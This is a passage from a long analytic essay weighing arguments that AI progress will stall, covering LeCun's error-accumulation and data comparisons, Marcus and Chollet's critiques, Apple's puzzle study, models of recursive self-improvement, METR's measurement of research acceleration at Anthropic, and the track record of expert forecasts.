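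That is a big improvement, but it doesn't refute LeCun, because the chance of success still falls exponentially and is back below 1 percent at 5,000 tokens. Fixing a constant share of errors only lets answers be ten times as long for the same chance of success. To avoid this exponential decline, a model must be able to go back and fix a mistake no matter how long ago it made it. Miranda suggests picturing a model that is either on track or off track. If it goes off track with probability 0.01 at each step, and once off track gets back with probability 0.09 at each step, the chance that it is on track settles at 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01), or 90 percent, no matter how long the answer is.

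Miranda proposes to test whether real systems behave like this, but doesn't claim to have shown it. The answer presumably depends on whether the model gets a reliable signal when it makes a mistake. A program can fail its tests and a proof checker can reject a proof, but nothing comparable will flag a bad step in a business plan.

The other two assumptions also look doubtful. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which only about 9 percent of the tokens in ordinary text depended on distant context. Grammar and the neighbouring words largely determine the rest. If only 45 of our 500 tokens can go badly wrong, each with a probability of 1 percent, the answer is right about 64 percent of the time even without corrections. Reasoning errors also tend to differ from one attempt to the next, so developers can sample several answers and take the most common.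 In one experiment, this raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. It doesn't help when the model lacks a fact, since it then makes the same mistake every time. Arbuzov and colleagues admit that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their model together.

LeCun has acknowledged that his argument's assumption that errors are independent is a strong one, in a 2024 interview cited by Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. But errors do accumulate to some extent. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that this accumulation increased older models' errors by more than 70 percent when they always chose the most likely next token. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) still treats an early mistake as corrupting all the text after it. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) describes the same danger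 but proposes training models to erase their faulty steps, which treats the problem as a defect to fix and not a reason to abandon language models. It seems to be no more than a defect, since models already write working programs far longer than a page.

### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun also argues that we will never reach human-level AI by training on text alone, because a four-year-old has already taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. He restated this argument in a November 2026 interview reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. At three bytes per token, this comes to between 60 and 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100. A child of four has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about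 2 megabytes a second to the brain, which comes to about 115 terabytes.

He used to put the gap much higher. Business Today's *'Humans get a lot smarter than that'* gives his figures from 2023:

| | 2023 version | November 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Text for training | 20 TB | 60–90 TB |
| Child's waking time | 2 years (8,760 hours) | 4 years (16,000 hours) |
| Visual data per second | 20 MB | 2 MB |
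| Visual data in total | about 600 TB | about 115 TB |
| Child's advantage | about 30 times | less than 2 times |

The models' training data has grown in the meantime, but most of the change comes from LeCun using a tenth of his earlier figure for the optic nerve. His conclusion never depended on the exact ratio, but the revision suggests that we shouldn't put much weight on that number.

The comparison does show that text is a small part of the data a learner could use. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* quotes LeCun as saying that all public internet text is equivalent to about half an hour of uploads to YouTube. This is also a reply to the worry that developers will run out of human writing, because if they can learn to use video as well as they use text, they are far from running out of data.

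LeCun's comparison doesn't show that models need to see. Bytes measure storage, not knowledge, and a child staring at a blank wall still receives 2 megabytes a second. People blind from birth miss nearly all of those 115 terabytes, yet they learn to reason as well as anyone else. Comparing equal quantities also doesn't show which kind of data is more useful for learning. A language model trained on as many bytes as a toddler receives can write software, which no toddler can do. LeCun's conclusion is also about training on text alone, and developers already train their leading models on images and sound too, and reward them for solving problems.

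This argument is in some tension with another of LeCun's. In 2023 he complained that people and animals become clever with "vastly smaller amounts of training data" than language models, which read more than a person could in 20,000 years. If a child takes in as much data as a model, the child isn't obviously the more efficient learner. LeCun can reconcile the two claims by saying that sight and touch teach a child how the physical world works, after which the child can learn a lot from a few words. This is plausible, and would help to explain why, as he often points out, no robot can yet do what a cat can.

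His alternative is a *world model*. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he defined this as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the next state. A robot with a good world model could predict that pushing a cup to the left will knock it off the table. It could then plan by imagining many sequences of actions and choosing the one with the best predicted result. He says language models can't predict the consequences of actions in this way.

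Training such a system to predict video frame by frame works poorly, because nobody can predict how every leaf on a tree will move. LeCun's proposed design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, turns each scene into a more abstract summary and predicts only the next summary. The summary can leave out details like the leaves' movement while still keeping track of an object such as a cup.

Language models may already have something like a world model. To predict the next sentence of a story about a cup near the edge of a table, it helps to represent the cup. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this idea by training a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found that they could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. An Othello board has only 64 squares, so the result is little evidence about how well models represent everyday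 physical scenes. But it shows that a system trained only to predict the next symbol can come to represent what the symbols describe. The Decoder reports a similar disagreement between LeCun and the physicist Adam Brown, who cited models' success on Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data.

LeCun has recently made a large exception to his doubts. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that he said at a press event in Seoul in October 2026 that current AI merely replays accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. Those are two of the main skills that people use to do AI research.

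Even if LeCun is right about world models, advanced AI may not be far off. He told an audience in June 2026 that a data centre full of geniuses is "not going to happen next year", but that doesn't rule out its happening in ten years. New designs can spread quickly once they work. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and ChatGPT appeared five years later.

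### Familiar problems and new ones

The psychologist Gary Marcus thinks that neural networks do well on problems like those in their training data and badly on really new ones. In the 1990s, he illustrated this by training a small network to copy binary numbers, but showing it only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, it copied every digit except the last, which it changed to 0. A person who saw the same examples would probably have guessed that the rule was "copy the number".

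Marcus has argued ever since that larger networks have the same weakness. They fill in the gaps between examples but may fail on cases outside the range of those examples, in ways no child would. He recommends combining neural networks with programs that work on explicit symbols and rules.

Marcus's opponents can say that developers keep widening the range of problems they train models on. If a model fails on some type of problem this year, the company trains the next one on thousands of problems of that type. Marcus replies that the world will always produce cases nobody thought to include. That seems right, and it is why driverless cars took so much longer than their makers promised. But such cases matter less if they are rare, or if the model can use tools. A language model that multiplies large numbers unreliably can write and run a short program to multiply them. This combination of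 a neural network and a conventional program is more or less the hybrid that Marcus recommends, so he could be right about neural networks and still be wrong to expect slow progress.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, a software engineer who spent many years at Google, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Very roughly, a system counts as more intelligent if it does well at tasks that differ more from what it has met before, and if it needs less built-in knowledge and practice to do so. Suppose two students get the same exam mark, one after ten hours of study and the other after memorizing ten thousand past papers. They have the same skill, but we would bet on the first if the examiners changed the syllabus. Chollet thinks that developers can reach almost any level of skill with enough practice data, so a high score on a familiar type of test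 is very weak evidence of intelligence.

He published a set of puzzles called ARC to measure what he cares about. Each shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy. Language models did very badly on them for years but have since become much better.

Chollet's definition is a good one for many purposes, but his argument is more reassuring about some routes to catastrophe than others. Inefficient learning is expensive but possible, and AI companies have a great deal of money. A system that needed a million practice runs to become an expert hacker would be just as dangerous as one that needed ten. Inefficiency matters more where nobody can supply the practice. For example, there are no successful world takeovers to train on, so a machine that learned only from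 masses of examples might be poor at taking over the world.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many people took as proof of these doubts. They tested *reasoning models*, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised gradually. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

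On the easiest puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but beyond a certain difficulty both kinds failed completely. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write out less reasoning, although they had plenty of room left. Even when the researchers put the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models began to fail at about the same number of disks.

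Alex Lawsen, who makes grants for work on AI safety, replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He argued that the models sometimes stopped because a full list of moves would have been longer than the output they were allowed. When he asked instead for a program that would print the moves, they did well. Another of the puzzles involved ferrying pairs of people over a river by boat. Lawsen pointed out that some of its larger versions have no solution, and that the researchers had marked the models wrong for not solving them. He later said that he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but the point about the river puzzle was correct.

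Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then reran the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and their results partly supported each side. When tested on river-crossing puzzles that have solutions, the model solved cases with more than 100 pairs of people. But it still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when it could work in stages, so the limit on output can't be the whole explanation.

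LeCun's formula offers a more ordinary explanation for part of the collapse. A tower of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Suppose a model gets one move in a thousand wrong and never recovers. It will finish 7 disks (127 moves) about 88 percent of the time, 10 disks (1,023 moves) about 36 percent of the time, and 12 disks (4,095 moves) less than 2 percent of the time. The model is just as accurate on each move of the larger puzzles, even though the drop looks like a sudden failure of reasoning. A person working without paper would do no better. The formula doesn't explain why the models wrote out less reasoning as the puzzles got harder, which is the paper's most interesting result.

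Marcus thought the paper was very damaging to language models, and noted that computers were solving the Tower of Hanoi in 1957. He is right that a machine with general intelligence should be able to follow a simple procedure for a thousand steps. But a model that can write a program to carry out the procedure can do most of what anyone would want from it on this puzzle.

Many researchers share the general doubt. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey with 475 respondents. Of these, 76 percent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. About two-thirds of the respondents were from universities, and just over half were from North America. Respondents chose to take part, so they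 may not be typical of the field.

This result doesn't show that respondents think advanced AI is far off, because they weren't asked about dates. Someone who doubts that scaling current approaches will be enough could still expect the missing idea next year. It is also unclear what "current approaches" included. Reasoning models had been public for only a few months when the report came out, and respondents could have counted them either as scaling or as the kind of new idea that scaling needed.

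### When would AI research feed on itself?

If today's methods need new ideas, AI might help find them. I. J. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" in which each machine would design a better one. Many people who expect superintelligence soon rely on some version of this idea. Sceptics about timing therefore often argue that AI will not speed up its own development by much.

Their main reason is that research has diminishing returns, because the easy discoveries come first. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The philosopher David Thorstad relies partly on this evidence in his 2024 criticism of the intelligence explosion. He adds that a process can go no faster than its slowest essential part, so the time needed to manufacture chips might still limit the progress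 of a brilliant machine. He also observes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in chess ratings and weather forecasting.

The last of these is the weakest, because it depends on the scale used to measure progress. A chess player who gains 400 rating points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about ten, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in odds. Diminishing returns are a much better objection, but they don't settle the matter on their own. Each discovery may be harder than the last, but the AI looking for it is also better, and we need to know which effect is stronger.

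Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this into a condition that researchers can try to measure. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI algorithms, so that when A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. Now hold the number of researchers and chips fixed, and suppose that a 1 percent rise in A raises the flow of new improvements by E percent. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(E−1), which gives three cases:

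- If E is 0.5, growth halves each time A quadruples, and progress fizzles out.
- If E is exactly 1, growth is steady.
- If E is 1.5, growth doubles each time A quadruples, and progress keeps accelerating with no extra people or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues call the last case *self-sustaining acceleration*. Contrary to what Good supposed, handing all AI research over to machines doesn't guarantee it, because E could still be below 1 with no people involved.

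E is the sum of two effects. The first is that past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, and in most industries this effect alone is well below 1. The second is that better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find further algorithms. People worry about this loop, and it has to be large enough to bring E up to 1.

Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition so that the product of three terms must exceed 1. One term is the return to research, which they take to be about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the resources going into research have both roughly tripled each year. Another is the effect of efficiency on capability, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points. The third is the effect of capability on research. It must exceed about 1/6.5, meaning that each extra point on the index must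 make AI research about 15 percent more productive.

There is almost no direct evidence on this last term, so the estimate relies on a survey. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that a recent model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded, which was not enough to make the loop self-sustaining. That would have taken about a tenfold gain.

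Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which makes their conclusion safer, but other inputs could overturn it. They list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year instead of threefold. At that rate, if research resources still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent a point, below their estimate of 9. But those resources may have grown faster too, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding rose 100-fold in six months. Because the inputs are so uncertain, I trust the method more than the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues also think the loop is getting stronger, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

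A loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut the computing for that process to zero, the total would only halve. The need to run experiments may also slow progress. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a finished model. Even if AI generated many more good ideas, testing them would still have to wait for available chips.

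The loop might also improve only some abilities. An AI that optimizes algorithms gets a clear score for each attempt, but there is no such score for political judgment. Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), under the heading *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, that machines can become good at real problems only through slow and costly contact with the real world. This is a serious objection to the idea that AI will suddenly become superintelligent at everything, but a weaker objection to a sudden jump in programming and hacking, which a machine can practise inside a data centre.

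### What the laboratories have measured

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Ramez Naam thinks the AI companies' own figures support the sceptics. OpenAI found that its models, working without human help, completed 86 percent of real research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimates that the models could complete tasks of about 15 minutes 80 percent of the time, and that this length had changed little by July 2026. Extrapolating from benchmarks would have suggested about four hours for one of OpenAI's models that summer. Anthropic reported that its models collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of its research tasks but completed none of them autonomously.

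Naam concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough, so even people who agree that the loop can't yet sustain itself disagree a good deal about how much stronger it must get. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam adds that running many copies of a model at once helps it solve problems faster but does much less to help it solve harder ones.

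His evidence is a useful corrective to benchmarks, but the loop doesn't quite depend on AI succeeding without help. A researcher who supervises ten AI agents and has to rescue each of them once an hour may still get several times as much done, even though none of the agents is autonomous. Researchers probably also give models harder jobs as the models improve, which would keep the success rate down even while research sped up.

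METR, a non-profit organization that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic to find out how much research had sped up. It published its conclusions on 5 November 2026, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the present acceleration, perhaps 80 percent according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

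There are several reasons to be cautious about the reported speed-up. Infobae notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speed-up was only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who defended the redactions by saying that the details would help others go faster. He may be right, but outsiders can't check METR's reasoning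 without those details.

The most dramatic figure is also the least reliable. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, this would put the loop near the threshold. But the figure came from informal polls on Slack, and METR called such answers very weak evidence. METR had already complained in May 2026 that one of Anthropic's staff surveys was too small and too poorly framed to be much use for assessing risk. Saving one person's time also doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor, especially if everyone is waiting for the same chips.

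METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but wasn't confident that it would have spotted one. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. Naam remained unconvinced. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also from November, reports that the length of real tasks OpenAI's models could handle had grown far more slowly since June than popular forecasts implied. Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, cites a similar argument from the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. The same post quotes the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who takes the opposite view and thinks AI research resembles mathematics, in which models went from getting four-digit sums wrong in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in 88 hours.

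Naam and METR could both be right. A laboratory can double its speed even if none of its models can work alone for an hour, and doubling its speed doesn't mean the acceleration will sustain itself. If E is below 1, the extra speed will fade unless the company keeps adding people and chips.

But ruling out an intelligence explosion is not enough to show that AGI is far off. If AGI was twenty years away at the old pace of progress, a single doubling of that pace makes it ten years away. Noah Smith, the economist who published Naam's essay on his blog, is agnostic about whether an explosion will happen and thinks the AI of 2040 will look godlike either way.

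## How have predictions of slow progress fared?

Many people who argue about whether AI will stall have also predicted what it would or wouldn't do by a given date. We can check these predictions without settling what intelligence is. Sceptics have mostly been wrong about which tests machines would fail, and enthusiasts about how soon machines would take over whole jobs.

### Pinker's forecasts

*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) includes an essay in which Pinker asked whether each larger version of GPT would avoid the silly blunders of the one before, and answered, "Perhaps, though I doubt it". He thought enormous training sets could at best make up for the lack of a model of the world. He also observed that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could imitate one. He said this was because the program had no way to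 represent what a person intends to say.

Less than a year later, two New York lawyers filed a brief that ChatGPT had helped to write. The judge fined them because the brief cited cases that didn't exist. Pinker was wrong about what people would use these systems for, but he had good reason not to trust them with such work.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), Pinker described asking ChatGPT whether Mabel, who was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m., was alive at noon. It replied that it had no information about noon. Later models answer such questions easily. Asked about the future, Pinker said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially, but it will improve."

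Whether that forecast failed depends on the scale used to measure progress. The length of task that models can complete has grown exponentially, but the best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown linearly since 2024, by a fairly steady 14 or 15 points a year. Pinker also predicted, correctly so far, that blunders would become rarer without disappearing and that machines would continue to outperform people at some tasks but not others.

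Alexander accuses Pinker of underestimating each new model, starting in 2019, when GPT-2 was new. Pinker's statements from 2022 and 2023 are milder than the accusation suggests, but they also tend to underestimate the models. ITHome reports that in his open letter of September 2026, Pinker admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected companies to release them so recklessly.

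Some people who now worry about AI made the same mistake. *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) quotes Aaronson saying he "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". He had dismissed the idea that human-level AI would emerge once computers matched the brain's processing power as one of the stupidest he'd ever heard.

### Marcus's questions

In January 2020 Gary Marcus gave critics something more precise to check, a list of simple prompts that GPT-2 completed absurdly. Given a prompt in which someone puts two trophies on a table and then adds another, it gave the total as five. That August he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a similar list for GPT-3. In one of GPT-3's completions, a teaspoon of grape juice in a glass of cranberry juice killed the drinker.

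In June 2022 Alexander, in *My Bet*, put fifteen of these prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. The model got between five and seven of the nine GPT-2 questions right, depending on how strict the marking is, and about four and a half of the other six. He concluded that Marcus's examples usually stop working within a year or two, but allowed that Marcus might still be right about some deeper deficiency.

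Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, accepted that the models had improved but saw "zero qualitative change". He also passed on a good objection from Davis, that Alexander had retested only the questions the old model got wrong, so he couldn't have noticed if the new one had become worse at others. Because the models' answers are partly random, retesting only the failures can also make a model seem to improve when it hasn't. If a model gets a random half of its answers right, and is asked thirty questions and then asked again the fifteen or so it failed, it will get seven or eight of those right the second time. When Davis ran the full set of questions from August 2020, he found a more modest improvement, with some backsliding.

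In 2023 *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 had answered all fifteen questions correctly. This is very unlikely to be luck, since a model that was right half the time would do it about once in 33,000 attempts. However, the questions had been on the internet for years and may have been in GPT-4's training data. One commenter rephrased a couple of them and got equally good answers, but that is a very small sample.

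Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of failures within a day of getting full access to GPT-4. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander turned the bet down because he also expected them to. Users did find plenty of failures, but since both Marcus and Alexander had expected this, the result doesn't favour either of them.

Marcus and Alexander disagreed more usefully about whether AGI would need new methods. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus put the chance that it would need a new paradigm at 90 percent, compared with Alexander's 60 percent. Marcus gave less than a 20 percent chance that scaling up the designs of 2022 would be enough. He also promised to post a video admitting his mistake if a GPT-10 that was "just like GPT-3", only bigger, could watch films and answer subtle questions about the characters.

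Nobody will ever run that test, because developers made GPT-3 bigger but also added training by reward, long written reasoning, and outside tools. Marcus can count the tools as a step towards his hybrid systems, but his critics disagree. In 2025 *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* argued that reasoning models are still language models with extra reinforcement learning. Even if AI did need a paradigm shift, the change took only about two years.

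Marcus has a standing offer to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that there will be no AGI by 2029, but Musk never replied.

### Forecasters who were paid to be right

The record of people who forecast for prizes or professional reputation is better evidence than that of pundits, who don't usually lose anything by being wrong. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI test scores from a professional forecasting service. The forecasters expected the best system to score about 13 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, and the actual score was about 50 percent. But they overestimated progress on robustness, which here meant recognising images altered to fool the system.

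In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that included AI specialists and *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median specialist said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2035. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at about 2 percent, and the specialists at about 9 percent.

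Most of these forecasters expected too little progress, even though they had no theory to defend. Mathematics may be a special case, because its answers are so easy to check. But the error was large, and the forecasters knew that companies were working hard on mathematics.

### Predictions that came too early

Predictions of rapid progress have a longer history of failure. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research and later a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but by 1985 they could do very little of it.

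Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did. Software has since become very good at reading many kinds of scan, but the New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the paper that he had been thinking only of image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, which also includes advising other doctors, talking to patients, carrying out procedures and taking legal responsibility for the diagnosis.

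*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and others, describes AI taking over its own development during 2027. In early 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The scenario has AI surpassing the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 percent of the pace, this would take about 35 months, until March 2028. An error of a year is a real miss, but it is much smaller than the error in a forecast that is decades too late.

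In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus approvingly quotes the writer Casey Mock's claim that the predictions of people who fear AI doom have been wrong "nearly without exception". That is hard to reconcile with the results of the forecasting tournaments. It is fairer to say that people underestimate how soon machines will pass a given test and overestimate how much will change when they pass it.

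### What the tests have measured

Someone who thinks a whole class of problems will stay hard for AI should be able to build a test that models keep failing, and several groups have tried to.

François Chollet's ARC puzzles are the best-known attempt. When a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025, leading models scored in the low single digits. Within a year, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 77 percent. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model at the release in March 2026 scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September.

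The foundation also reported a score of 99.9 percent for Astra, which many people quoted. The two scores differ because the model was run with a different *harness*, the software that controls what information a model receives and what is kept between moves. The higher score came from a harness with memory features that OpenAI had designed, and the lower from a standard one that treats every company's models alike. The standard score is the right one for comparing models, but the higher score may be more relevant for judging what a company could build, since people can use a model with the harness that works best with it.

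FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems with answers a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5 percent. Epoch later found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected set, with 43 in Tier 4. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of them, and then the last one. The result calls for caution because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to many of its problems, and because a model can sometimes find a correct number without being able to prove it's correct. Even so, the problems would take a specialist days or weeks.

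Zvi Mowshowitz thinks we should expect scores to leap from almost nothing to almost everything like this. Scores on a fixed test usually follow an S-curve, he points out, because its hardest questions tend not to be much harder than its easiest. Suppose a high-jump competition has fifty bars, all set between 1.90 and 2.00 metres. An athlete who improves steadily from 1.80 to 2.10 will score nothing for a long time and then suddenly get full marks. The jump in the score exaggerates how suddenly the athlete improved.

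METR's *time horizon* avoids this problem by using tasks of very different lengths. METR first times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then has AI systems attempt them. It fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to how long a task takes a person. The model's 50 percent horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. In METR's table of January 2026, this horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It therefore grew 61-fold, doubling about every five months. METR itself estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024.

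The most recent values are the least reliable. In May 2026, METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than that. If a model succeeds at nearly all the tasks, its success curve falls to 50 percent beyond the longest ones, and the estimate depends on a handful of results. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20 percent. We therefore can't tell from this measure whether progress has sped up or slowed down since the spring.

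Developers have kept working in the meantime. In November 2026 Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several tests, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra three points behind and Google's Gemini 4 Neon four points behind.

### What still lags

A model that succeeds at a task only half the time is not much use to an employer. METR also publishes 80 percent horizons, which are far shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 percent horizon was about an hour, and its 80 percent horizon was about 15 minutes.

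That ratio of four fits a simple rule in which the odds of success equal the horizon divided by the length of the task. At a quarter of the horizon, the odds are 4 to 1, or 80 percent. Odds of 99 to 1 require a task 99 times shorter than the horizon, so a model with a 16-hour horizon would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR's data can't establish that the rule holds for tasks so much shorter than the horizon, but the rule illustrates how a model can often complete tasks that take a person two days and still need someone to check its work.

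The same rule suggests that the need for higher reliability delays progress but doesn't block it. If the ratio between the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons stays the same, both double at the same rate, and the 80 percent horizon lags by two doublings, which at recent rates is less than a year.

Open-ended research is harder to score and seems to lag further. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents unpublished research questions from two machine-learning projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the findings of both resulting papers. Two cases are too few to settle much. Mowshowitz describes a test that Anthropic uses to measure taste in AI safety research. Once a shortcut is removed, newer models do worse on it than older ones, and some score below chance. As he says, this may only mean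 that the models have a different research philosophy from the people who wrote the answers. A model that knew nothing would score at chance, so scoring below chance requires consistent disagreement with those answers. He also thinks AI has become little better at persuasion in 2026.

AI has smaller effects on output than on activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found, in work that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but the number of software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. Writing code was evidently not the only constraint, since people still have to decide what to build, check it and persuade others to use it.

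This repeats the pattern of Hinton's prediction about radiologists, and it is the best evidence for expecting AI to change the economy slowly. It is weaker evidence about catastrophe, because a company adopts AI only when it trusts the results, while an attacker may be satisfied with AI that breaks into one computer in five.

### How experts' dates have moved

Experts' forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive have moved earlier overall, though not steadily or in every case. The project AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The table shows its results alongside two more recent sources.

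| Who answered | When | What AI must be able to do | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2022 | The same | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2026 | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
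| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | July 2026 | Pass a long conversational test, two sets of written problems and a test of assembling a model car | October 2032 |

The median forecast in the AI Impacts surveys barely changed over six years, then shifted thirteen years earlier over the next year. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. If one product can change researchers' minds that much, they can't have had very firm grounds for their earlier answers.

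The wording of the question makes an even bigger difference. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2116, 69 years after the median for tasks, although the two should be close because occupations are made up of tasks. Perhaps respondents pictured a machine passing a test when asked about tasks, and machines replacing workers such as nurses when asked about occupations.

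Researchers have done better on narrower questions. In 2016 they expected AI to be able to write a high-school essay by 2026 and drive a lorry by 2027. AI could write such essays about three years early, and a company began running driverless lorries in Texas in 2025.

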